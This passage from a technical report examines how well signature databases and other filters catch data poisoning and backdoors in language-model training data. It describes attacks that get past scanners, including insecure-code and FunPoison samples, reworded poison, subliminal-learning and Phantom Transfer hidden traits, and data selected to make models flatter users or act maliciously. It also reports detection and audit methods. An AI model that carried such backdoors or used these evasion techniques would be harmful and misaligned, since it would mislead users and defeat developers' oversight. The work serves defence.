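| 50 | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 97.9% | 92.1% |

Combining 13 products made the attack somewhat less effective but did not stop it. The hundred copies for one program made up only 0.06% of the training data, but the copies for all 60 programs made up 3.7%, which an attacker would find hard to get into a real dataset. The experiment also assumed that the developer would collect the altered files and not discard them as near-duplicates.

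A test on VirusTotal was less favourable to the attacker. An average of 26 products flagged the altered clean programs, up from 0 and well above the roughly ten that dataset builders commonly require before they label a file malicious. For altered malware, the average fell from 52 to 29, so most of these files would probably still have been labelled correctly.

Yang and colleagues tried six existing defences against poisoning. With labels from all 13 products, the most effective one reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 82%. They also recommend four measures that they did not test: recording where each file came from, treating antivirus verdicts as only one piece of evidence, limiting the number or influence of very similar files, and running or inspecting files on which the products disagree or whose verdicts suddenly change.

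The same problem could arise if a developer used a poisoning database to label documents for a learned detector. A poisoned page altered to avoid every signature would go into the training data as clean, and the detector could learn to pass similar pages. The developer could reduce this risk by labeling pages without a match as "unknown" and having someone review those that closely resemble a known poisoned sample.

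## Known poison in altered form

Once a poisoned sample is in a signature database, an attacker can change its wording or layout and use it again. Malware authors do the same with their programs, and antivirus companies have developed several methods to recognise the altered versions. Many of these methods involve running the program, so they can't be used on most documents in a training corpus.

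### Malware that changes with every copy

Polymorphic malware changes its bytes while keeping its function. The antivirus company Bitdefender describes a kind that encrypts its original code with a different method and key each time it copies itself. For example, suppose the code is the word "soup" and the encryption moves each letter forward in the alphabet. Moving the letters one place produces a copy containing "tpvq", and moving them two places produces one containing "uqwr". A signature for "soup" matches neither copy, and a signature for "tpvq" misses the second.

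However, the malware has to decrypt its code before it can do anything. Antivirus software can take advantage of this through emulation, which Bitdefender calls its "ultimate weapon" against polymorphic malware. The scanner runs the program in a simulated computer, waits for the decrypted code to appear in memory, and searches it there. Both copies then contain "soup" again, so the original signature works.

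Some malware rewrites its own code. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes programs that turn into a different version of themselves each time they run but still serve the same purpose. Searching memory for a stored string may then find no match.

For such cases, antivirus software also uses broader patterns and rules about behaviour. Microsoft lists several in its description of Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Heuristic rules detect characteristics that resemble those of known malware. Behaviour monitoring tracks running programs and blocks certain activities according to predetermined rules. Defender can also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, where a machine-learning detector classifies the file's behaviour.

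A behavioural rule is still a stored pattern, but it describes something the attacker can't easily change. Ransomware that encrypts people's documents has to open and alter them, however its author writes the code.

AI may make altered versions easier to produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun to use AI-enabled malware that changes its behaviour while running. So far, little AI-linked malware seems to reach its targets. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use.

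### What carries over to training data

A corpus scanner already decodes and normalises text, which is roughly equivalent to decryption. This works when a fixed procedure can undo the change, as with a compressed page, an unusual character encoding, or the string "tpvq", which becomes "soup" when each letter is moved back one place in the alphabet. It does not work for rewording, because the original wording cannot be recovered from the reworded sentence.

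Emulation is possible only for code. Running the programs in a collection would show what each one does but not what a model would learn from it. Code with a security weakness often gives the right answer in ordinary use, which is why programmers overlook such weaknesses.

The closest counterpart to behaviour monitoring is testing the trained model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) does this for models that write code. For each type of weakness, it uses 20 prompts that should normally lead a model to write secure code. A model that keeps producing the weakness anyway is suspect. But by then the developer has already paid for the training, and the result does not identify the poisoned samples.

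That leaves broader patterns, which a scanner can apply to the data before training. For text and pictures, these include the near matches described earlier, and for code, rules about the structure of a program.

### Insecure code with unchanged descriptions

Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested how well such rules detect poison in training data for models that write Python. Each sample paired a description of a programming task with code that performed it. The poisoned samples had insecure code in place of the secure code, but the new code still performed the task, the description was unchanged, and there was no trigger to search for.

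The training set had 1,200 samples, of which 0 to 20% were poisoned. Improta scanned it with Semgrep, a free tool that compares the structure of code with a set of rules. Semgrep can check short fragments that would not run on their own, which suits training data. The rules came from public collections and covered common weaknesses, such as running commands from an untrusted source or exposing private information. They were not written for this attack, so the experiment tested a related filter, not a database of known poison.

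| Poisoned samples | Found | Missed | Clean samples flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – | – |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 30% | 58% |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 54% | 61% |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 80% | 62% |

Recall was close to 60% at every level of poisoning, as one would expect from a tool that judges each sample separately, regardless of how much poison is elsewhere in the dataset. Precision rose mainly because there was more poison to find.

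The number of false positives also fell, from 91 to 38, when insecure code replaced 240 secure samples at 20% poisoning. If the rest of the dataset stayed the same, Semgrep had been flagging 53 of those 240 secure samples, or 22%, compared with only 4% of the other 960. It flagged 62% of the insecure versions of the same tasks. The likely explanation is a weakness in the rules, whose matches apparently depended partly on the kind of task, perhaps because the secure and insecure versions often call the same functions.

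In a real corpus, poison would probably be much rarer than 5%. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 code samples were poisoned and Semgrep performed as it did here, with 60% recall and a 7.6% false positive rate (91 of 1,200). It would find 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flag about 7,600 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged samples would be poisoned. The false positive rate might be lower on ordinary code, however, because Improta's dataset drew on collections designed to test the security of AI-written code.

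### Looking inside the model instead

Improta also tried two methods that need no stored patterns and instead examine the internal representations of a model trained on the suspect data. Both did worse than Semgrep.

The first was spectral signatures, a search for statistical outliers. Improta applied it to three models. At 5% poisoning it found 10% of the poisoned samples with CodeBERT, 28% with CodeT5+ and 8% with AST-T5, compared with 58% for Semgrep. The CodeBERT result was no better than picking samples at random, because the method had flagged about a tenth of the dataset. Its best result came with CodeT5+ at 20% poisoning, where half of the flagged samples were poisoned but the method missed three quarters of the poison.

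The second method, activation clustering, records the activity in the model's last hidden layer for each sample and uses it to sort the samples into two groups. Poisoned samples should form their own group. Improta tried four versions, which used different standard techniques to simplify the recorded numbers and form the groups.

On data with no poison, the results varied widely between versions of the method. With CodeT5+, one version wrongly flagged 1% of the samples and another flagged 61%. These false alarms may be partly due to the method always looking for two groups, even when there is only one kind of sample. On poisoned data, the method's best F1 score (precision and recall combined) was 0.40, at 20% poisoning, where Semgrep scored 0.70.

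These comparisons come from one small dataset in one programming language. The models are also old and small by current standards. CodeBERT dates from 2020, and the other two have about 220 million parameters each. CodeBERT wrote poor code even without poison, so its internal representations may not have been good enough for either method to work. Both methods might do better with larger models, but Semgrep's figures would stay the same because it does not use a model.

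### Poisoned programs that set off no extra alarms

*TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Manoel and colleagues, 2023) showed that poison for code models could get past both static analysis (checking code without running it) and filters for suspicious sequences.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train in Vain*, tested FunPoison, a different kind of poison that makes a model worse at programming in general. They intend it for people who publish code but do not want others to train models on it. FunPoison adds short fragments to a program that run without changing its results. A small model called DeepSeek-Coder solved 31% of a set of programming tasks before further training and 38% after training on clean code. It solved 20% when 10% of the training samples were poisoned.

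The researchers checked 984 Java programs with CodeQL, another tool that searches code for known problems. They used 33 rules, including rules for redundant code, incorrect use of functions and errors in handling exceptions. CodeQL raised exactly the same alarms for the clean and poisoned versions. All of them came from one rule, which flagged 4.3% of the programs in both versions, so the alarms did not help distinguish poisoned programs from clean ones.

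The 984 programs were six copies each of 164 tasks, so the test was less varied than one with 984 different tasks. Because the 33 rules were general, the test also doesn't show how well CodeQL would do with rules written from captured FunPoison samples. Writing such rules would require a pattern that recurs across the samples.

Running the programs, as an antivirus emulator does, would not have helped either, because they behaved normally. Xiao and colleagues ran both versions and found no differences in their outputs, errors or use of files. They also added FunPoison to 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used collection of Java code, and the modified library passed all 57,764 of the project's tests.

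Standardising the code's layout, a simple form of normalisation, did not remove the poison's effect on the model. Rewriting the code with a language model did little better. When asked to clean 500 poisoned programs, GPT-4 and a version of Code Llama achieved accuracies of 6% and 7%.

The researchers then tried four detectors that do not rely on a list of known attacks. KillBadCode looks for pieces of code that make a program unusually hard to predict, and DeCoMa looks for suspicious combinations in a simplified version of the code. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the results were:

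| Detector | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | Share of remaining data that was poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% |

Activation clustering appears to do best, but it was as erratic here as in Improta's experiment. When half the data was poisoned, it removed 65% of the clean samples and only 15% of the poisoned ones, which raised the poisoned share to 71%.

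### Reworded test questions

The best evidence about rewording in ordinary text comes from searches for test questions in training data, which usually look for shared word sequences. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for eight-word sequences from 208 tests. The search found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data. But *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions, so the low figure applies only to copies that keep much of the original wording.

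Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss. They examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates", items that differ in wording from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. One test question asks for a Python program that calculates the volume of a sphere. Its central line is:

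`volume = (4/3) * math.pi * r * r * r`

The training data contained this line in another programming language:

`return (4/3) * M_PI * pow(x, 3);`

A programmer sees at once that both lines express the same formula, but they share few characters. The researchers collected many such pairs for two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP, and checked which pairs the published filtering methods would have caught.

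| Method | CodeForces duplicates caught | MBPP duplicates caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared string of 50 characters (used for GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared sequence of 13 words (used for GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 80% resemblance, plus 13-word sequences | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate what the methods can do. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, which must have removed many of the easier matches before the researchers began. The researchers also defined duplicates broadly, including items that set a more general task than the test question. A lightly reworded copy of a poisoned document would be easier to find than those.

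Rewording helps an attacker only if the reworded text still affects the model, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that it can, at least for test questions. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact or reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points in both cases. Poison that depends on an exact trigger may survive rewording less well, because rewording the trigger changes the backdoor.

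Developers have started to add methods that compare meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, describes a two-stage search. The first stage shortlists pairs of training samples and test questions using both shared word sequences and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. In the second stage, a language model checks whether the training sample in each pair gives away the test question.

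The developers tested this on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two tests, including paraphrases and translations. The language model recognised 87.5% of the altered questions from one test and 79.1% from the other. It wrongly flagged only one of a similar number of unrelated samples from the same fields. The developers generated the alterations themselves, so people trying to avoid detection might produce ones that are harder to recognise.

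This method would suit poisoned samples that work through their meaning, such as a false claim repeated in many forms. It would be less useful for the film reviews with a rare trigger word, because their clean and poisoned versions are nearly identical.

### The cost of a broader signature

In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) measured the effect of broadening the definition of a match. The study compared sixteen collections of mathematics problems, about 1.67 million items, with the questions from six tests. Two reviewers judged a sample of possible matches without knowing which method had found them. The table gives the results for three collections Xin held out for the final check. The similarity scores come from embeddings and have a maximum of 1. Each rule that uses a similarity score also includes the matches from shared wording.

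| What counts as a match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact or nearly exact copy | 100% | 7% |
| Exact copy or enough shared wording | 70% | 30% |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity of at least 0.85 | 28% | 97% |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |

True recall is probably lower throughout, since the study could count only copies that at least one of its search methods had found.

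At the broadest setting, 52 of the 59 removals that Xin checked in detail were mistakes. The wrongly removed items were different problems from the test questions, though some had the same structure with other numbers. This setting still removed less than 1% of the collections overall, which a developer might accept. A language model that judged the possible matches did much better than any fixed threshold, with 98% precision and 98% recall.

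The right threshold also depended on the data. A similarity of at least 0.95 gave a precision of 82% on these three collections but only 21% on the others. A developer who tested a poisoning signature on one corpus could therefore get far more false positives on another.

The soup-recipe backdoor shows how an analyst might broaden a signature step by step. Suppose that a corpus of 100 million documents contains 400 poisoned ones, with 100 copies of each of these sentences:

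1. "When a message contains quillamp, answer with a soup recipe."
2. "If someone writes quillamp, give them a recipe for soup."
3. "If someone writes qui1lamp, give them a recipe for soup."
4. "If someone writes brindlop, give them a recipe for soup."

The analyst has seen only the first. The corpus also contains 30 news reports about "quillamp", 20 of which mention the soup recipe. Including those 20, there are 50,000 clean pages with both "soup" and "recipe". With these invented numbers, five possible entries would perform as follows:

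| Entry | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole first sentence | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| `quillamp` | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| `qui[l1]{2}amp` | 300 | 30 | 91% |
| `qui[l1]{2}amp` with "soup" and "recipe" | 300 | 20 | 94% |
| "soup" and "recipe" | 400 | 50,000 | 0.8% |

Allowing for the misspelling finds another 100 poisoned documents without flagging any additional clean ones, because ordinary pages do not contain "qui1lamp" either. Broadening an entry therefore does not always make it less precise. In Xin's results too, precision rose from 70% to 82% when the rule began to include the most similar items.

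Only the last entry matches the fourth sentence, because it is based on the soup recipe, which the attacker needs, and not on the trigger, which the attacker can replace at will. It also matches clean documents about soup. Compared with the entry above it, it flags 100 more poisoned documents and 49,980 more clean ones, or about 500 clean documents for each extra poisoned one. The clean documents make up only 0.05% of the corpus, but a model trained without them might learn very little about soup.

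The analyst could send the 50,400 flagged pages to a slower detector instead of deleting them. Alternatively, the analyst could keep the narrow entry and add a second one for "brindlop". The second entry would find the remaining 100 documents with few false positives, but someone would have to discover the new trigger first.

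## Novel poison and poison with no fixed pattern

A signature scanner misses a new trigger such as "brindlop" only until someone discovers the trigger. Some attacks would get past a scanner even after someone discovered them, because their poisoned samples have no common feature that distinguishes them from clean samples.

### New attacks that leave a pattern

The argument that a signature scanner misses new attacks has three premises:

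1. The scanner flags a sample only if the sample matches an entry in the database.
2. Every entry describes an attack that someone has already found.
3. A new attack matches none of the entries for earlier attacks.

If all three are true, the new attack passes as clean data.

The first premise is the detection rule. The second is true of hashes and trigger strings but not of general rules for insecure code, which can match attacks that nobody has seen, as Semgrep's rules did in Improta's test. The third can fail by accident. An attacker who invents a new trigger might reuse a paragraph from an older attack, or publish the documents on a domain that is already in the database, and an old entry would then catch the new attack. Developers can't rely on this, and an attacker who can run the same scanner can find the overlap and remove it.

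Suppose an attacker publishes the "brindlop" documents in January, a developer trains a model on them in April, and a researcher discovers the backdoor in September. The developer can then add one signature for the trigger, find every exact use of it in the corpus, and protect the next model by removing those documents, but the model trained in April still has the backdoor.

### When there is nothing to store

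A signature is useful only if it matches poisoned samples more often than clean ones. For a sample *x*, let *v*(*x*) be 1 if the scanner flags it and 0 if not. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of poisoned samples that are identical to *x*, and *c*(*x*) the share of clean samples that are. Then:

recall = Σ *p*(*x*) *v*(*x*)

false positive rate = Σ *c*(*x*) *v*(*x*)

If *p* and *c* are the same, the two sums are equal for any rule. A scanner that catches 5% of the poison will also flag 5% of the clean data, and deleting samples at random would work just as well. If *p* and *c* differ slightly, recall can exceed the false positive rate only slightly. This limit applies to any detector that classifies samples one at a time, including a learned one.

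Small differences can still show up across a whole dataset. Suppose 12% of poisoned answers end with an exclamation mark, compared with 10% of clean ones. The exclamation mark is almost useless as a signature, but about 1,200 of 10,000 poisoned answers would end with one, instead of the expected 1,000. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about 30, so anyone who knew the normal rate and thought to count exclamation marks would easily notice the excess.

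### Learning to love cats from numbers

The best evidence for this kind of poison comes from subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

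A database entry for "cat" would match none of this data, and nobody knows of a particular number that could replace it.

The effect is fragile and usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same original model. It also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the student's answers named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training, they named it 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. The effect appeared when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

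However, data may still be poisoned even if a student trained on it fails to learn the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) found that two Llama 3 models learned almost nothing from such data under the usual procedure, but the trait appeared when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing. Besides favourite animals, subliminal learning can transfer a backdoor, according to *Beyond Owls* (2026), though this too depended on the precise set-up.

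### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden traits could survive in more realistic data and get past filters meant to stop them. Their data were ordinary questions with short answers, written by a teacher model that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They used the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

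Before testing any defences, the researchers removed all samples that matched any of about 100 expressions for the topic. For the United Kingdom, these included "British", "Parliament" and "sterling". The list was in effect a signature database, written by people who already knew what the attack was about. A language model then rated each remaining sample three times for favourable sentiment towards the topic, and the researchers discarded any sample with a rating above zero. Models trained on the samples that were left still learned to favour the topic, even when the teacher and student models came from different companies.

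The samples look harmless. Both the pro-Catholic and the pro-British data include a question asking for the world's most famous painter, with the answer "Leonardo da Vinci." A signature for this sample would match both attacks and probably some ordinary quizzes. A developer could still store an exact hash of the whole dataset.

Draganov and colleagues then tried to filter the data. One filter looked for words that were more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset, and another used a language model as a judge. Each had a basic version, for a defender who suspects poisoning but knows no details, and an informed version. The informed word filter used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, and the informed judge had a full description of the attack, including the topic.

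To check that the basic filters worked, the researchers first ran them on a conventional attack from earlier research, whose poisoned samples contained the trigger "BadMagick". Both caught all of it. The table shows the share of poisoned samples that each filter flagged:

| Filter | "BadMagick" | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word frequency, basic | 100% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
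| Word frequency, informed | – | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 100% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Language-model judge, informed | – | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On clean data, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of the samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. The word filter did little better than chance, and the judge flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. This may be because the earlier screening had already removed the samples that a judge would find suspicious.

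The samples the informed judge removed suggest that some traces of the topic remained. One was a list of easily forgotten party supplies that included "bin liners", a British term. But such samples were rare, and removing them did not stop the attack.

To measure the attack's success, the researchers asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counted how often it named the topic. Models trained on clean data almost never did. For GPT-4.1, the results with the informed filters were:

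| Topic | 10% removed at random | Word frequency | Language-model judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Catholicism | 64% | 80% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 88% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| UK | 50% | 52% | 56% | 44% |

Random removal is the comparison because it does not target the poison. With only 50 questions per model, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Paraphrasing helped most. The researchers call the reductions marginal, but in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, while the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

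Four filters that look for unusual samples or clusters, including spectral signatures, left attack success rates of 30% to 82% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers also trained a classifier on captured samples of all four attacks, which is more than a defender facing a new attack would have. It sorted samples into five groups, one clean and four poisoned, and was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even so, removing the samples it judged poisoned reduced the Stalin attack's success rate to 0%. The other three attacks still worked 34% to 56% of the time. Captured samples can therefore help somewhat, even if nobody can turn them into a reliable signature.

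In another experiment, the model favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. The researchers had removed expressions for both topics from the poisoned samples, so even a scanner with an entry for the exact trigger would have found no poison. This backdoor also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

These results come from fine-tuning, not from training on a large web corpus. In most of the tests, every sample in the dataset was poisoned. Success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Attackers would find such proportions hard to achieve in a corpus of billions of documents, whereas some trigger attacks need roughly the same number of samples whatever the corpus size. The researchers also kept all the answers short. The data looked harmless to them, but they did not formally test whether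 human reviewers would notice anything.

Poison that resembles clean data also affects models other than language models. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes anomaly-based defences as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results of the six defences in their malware experiment, described earlier, to the same problem. Their altered files were valid programs that looked almost normal to the detectors, so removing the 5% most suspicious-looking files did not reliably remove the poison.

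### Samples that are harmful only together

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) shows that a fine-tuning dataset can teach a model to give harmful answers even if every sample is harmless on its own.

Suppose someone collects genuine restaurant reviews and keeps only those that praise soup or criticise salad. Each review is real and could appear in an honest dataset, but a model trained on the selection may learn to recommend soup to everyone. A signature for any of these reviews would flag the same review wherever else it appeared. The problem comes from the missing reviews, which a scanner cannot detect by checking the remaining ones one at a time.

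Hu and colleagues worked with a real dataset of this kind, made up of preference pairs, which developers use to teach models how to respond. Each pair has two answers to the same question and a label for the better one. Using a method from earlier research, they selected 25,000 of 740,000 existing pairs, without altering any, so that training on the selection would make a model flatter its users or behave maliciously.

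Their detection method, SALVE, examines the dataset as a whole and searches for a system prompt that would make a model likely to produce it. A program first adjusts a list of numbers, used in place of the prompt, until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best help the model predict the data. For data from a cat-loving teacher, one resulting prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

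SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teacher models that favored cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven methods that search for a prompt without asking the model to describe it never named the right animal. SALVE also worked on the selected preference pairs. For almost all the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which another language model could usually identify the hidden trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced generic prompts.

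SALVE's description can contain invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in one prompt recovered from the flattery data. It may also report only the most prominent trait in a dataset, and the researchers tested SALVE only on data they had designed to carry a trait. Even when SALVE works, it identifies the trait but not the samples responsible, so a developer might have to discard the whole dataset.

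Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effect of a dataset before training. They averaged the model's internal representations of the training samples and added this average to the model's internal activity while it answered test questions. A keyword search and a language-model judge had predicted none of the hidden preferences. The new method gave mixed results. The figures show how often the model named each target:

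| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the change for three of the four targets, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. For the fourth, New York, it predicted a small rise, but the figure fell almost to zero. The researchers also chose the most favourable strength setting for each prediction, and their datasets contained only samples selected to carry the preference. A developer would also have to know which questions to ask. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. In that study, the researchers found traces of the hidden trait in a model's internal activity, but thought they would probably have missed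 them without knowing the trait in advance.

A defender who knows how an attack works may be able to recognise individual poisoned samples. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of the attacks by Davies and colleagues using harmless questions, and gave a language model a full description of each. For each attack, the model removed all 1,035 altered samples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. So these attacks were new, but they had a pattern that a defender could use once they were discovered. Phantom Transfer, by contrast, got past a judge that had similarly detailed information.

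### What Cohen's proof rules out

People sometimes support the claim that perfect detection is impossible with a proof from the 1980s by Fred Cohen, a pioneer of research on computer viruses. *Cure of Computer Viruses* gives the argument. Suppose that a program called D can examine any other program and always say correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads by infecting others. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

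| D's verdict | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Does not spread | D is wrong |
| Not a virus | Spreads | D is wrong |

D is wrong whichever verdict it gives, so no detector can be right about every program. The proof still allows a detector that misses no viruses, such as one that flags every program, but its false positives would make it useless. The proof also does not indicate how often a practical detector will be wrong.

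The argument does not carry over directly to training data, because it needs a program that can run the detector and react to the verdict, and a document does neither. Even when the training data consists of programs, the concern is what a model learns from their text. Training is also a fixed procedure that ends, so a developer could in principle train a model on any dataset and check its answer to any particular question. Apart from the cost, the difficulty is that a practically endless number of questions might contain a trigger.

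An attacker can do something similar by changing a document until the scanner passes it, but defeating one scanner does not prove that every possible scanner must fail.

### A proof that some poison must be detectable

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. An attack that works must make a model trained on poisoned data behave differently from one trained on clean data, and in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* they prove that, under certain conditions, a statistical test can detect the difference.

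For example, a trigger could make an image classifier label military jets as airliners. The test compares two models, one trained on data known to be clean and the other on the suspect data. For each picture, it uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels under each model. This method compares how well a label fits the picture with how well the correct labels fit known examples, and drops labels that fit unusually badly. If the developer accepts an error rate of ε, each list contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

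If both datasets are clean and independent of each other, both lists contain the correct label with a probability of at least (1 − ε)². They then have at least that label in common. The probability that they have no label in common is therefore at most:

1 − (1 − ε)²

With ε = 5%, this is 9.75%. For a picture of a military jet with the trigger, the model trained on clean data lists "military jet", and the one trained on poisoned data lists only "airliner". The lists have no labels in common, so the test flags the picture.

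The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The developer has some data that is known to be clean.
- The order of the clean samples carries no information, a property that statisticians call exchangeability.
- Each sample has one of a fixed set of labels, so the proof does not cover models that write free text.
- The attack uses a trigger and is "effective" in a strict sense. The model trained on poisoned data must find only the attacker's label plausible, and the model trained on clean data must reject that label.

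The result depends heavily on the last assumption, which guarantees that the lists have nothing in common. An attack can succeed often without meeting this assumption in every case. In tests on small photographs of objects and animals, the attack worked 69% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate, and the detection test missed 48% of the poisoned pictures with ε at 5%. At the highest rate, the attack always worked and the test missed only 1.4%. False positive rates were between 0% and 1.6%, well below the theoretical limit.

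The researchers also tested Witches' Brew, an attack similar to the one in the dog-and-fish experiment. It worked in 35 of 100 attempts. The detection test missed 9% of the poison and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean data.

Esfandiari and colleagues do not rule out poisoned samples that individually follow the same distribution as clean ones, so their result is compatible with Phantom Transfer, which in any case involves free text. A successful attack must change the trained model, but the samples that cause the change need not contain anything that a database could store as a signature.

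### Approved data and recorded sources

A developer who accepts only data from an approved list, such as LAION's image hashes, does not need to recognise poison. But if someone had approved the Phantom Transfer data because it passed a word filter and a language-model judge, the poisoned samples would match the approved hashes and be accepted.

The guidance from the NSA and its partners suggests that developers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that what they supply is free from "known compromised data". A signature database could help suppliers check this, but a supplier could still honestly certify a dataset that contained a novel attack.

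The same guidance recommends a signed record of where data came from and how it has changed, kept in a database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Such records are especially useful when the poison has no pattern. If a developer learns that a teacher model had a hidden preference, they can use the records to find and remove everything the model wrote, without working out which samples carry the trait.

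This works only if someone discovers the problem with the teacher and the records are complete. Text from the open web often has no reliable record of who or what wrote it. The guidance also recommends content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and editing history. They help establish whether a file is authentic, but not whether its content is true.

### Tests of the trained model

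Developers can also look for the effects of poison after training. Draganov and colleagues tried several such audits on models with a hidden preference for Reagan. In the simplest audit, which worked best, they asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another language model to judge whether something was wrong with the answers. It flagged a problem in 100% of the tests on poisoned models, compared with 30% for a clean one. A developer who rejected every model that failed this audit would therefore reject some clean models too.

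Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another at length, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. A third audit had the model continue an unfinished answer, such as "My loyalty is to", with mixed results. Direct questions and unfinished answers were both much less effective on models with the backdoor.

An audit can also examine the model's weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for an unknown trait by training several copies of a model, each on a different dataset from the same teacher. The datasets might cover mathematics, coding and conversation. Each copy learns different skills, but if the teacher has a hidden trait, all of them should acquire it to a similar degree.

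The method compares how the weights change in each copy. It roughly divides the average change in each direction by the variance of that change between copies. Suppose a direction for arithmetic changes by 10 on average with a variance of 25, while a direction for liking owls changes by 1 with a variance of 0.01. The scores are 0.4 and 100, so the owl direction stands out even though its average change is much smaller. The developer can then exaggerate that direction and see whether the model starts to mention owls in answers to unrelated questions.

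Egan and colleagues used this method to recover hidden animal preferences without knowing them in advance, and could suppress them with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. The method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher and a separate training run for each. It can fail if the trait is much stronger in some datasets than in others, or if the model needs the trait to perform the tasks. It also finds a direction in clean data, so someone must check whether the direction is a hidden trait or a skill that all the datasets teach.

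## How much protection a partial database gives

A signature database can be worth having even if it misses some attacks. Antivirus databases miss new malware every day but remain useful because so much malware is old or closely related to older malware. A poisoning database would offer similar protection only if attackers also reused earlier attacks or close variants of them.

### Coverage as a product of three probabilities

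The database catches an attack if the attacker reuses a pattern from an earlier attack, someone recorded that pattern before the scan, and the entry still matches the new version. Coverage is the product of the three probabilities:

coverage = P(reused) × P(recorded | reused) × P(matches | reused and recorded)

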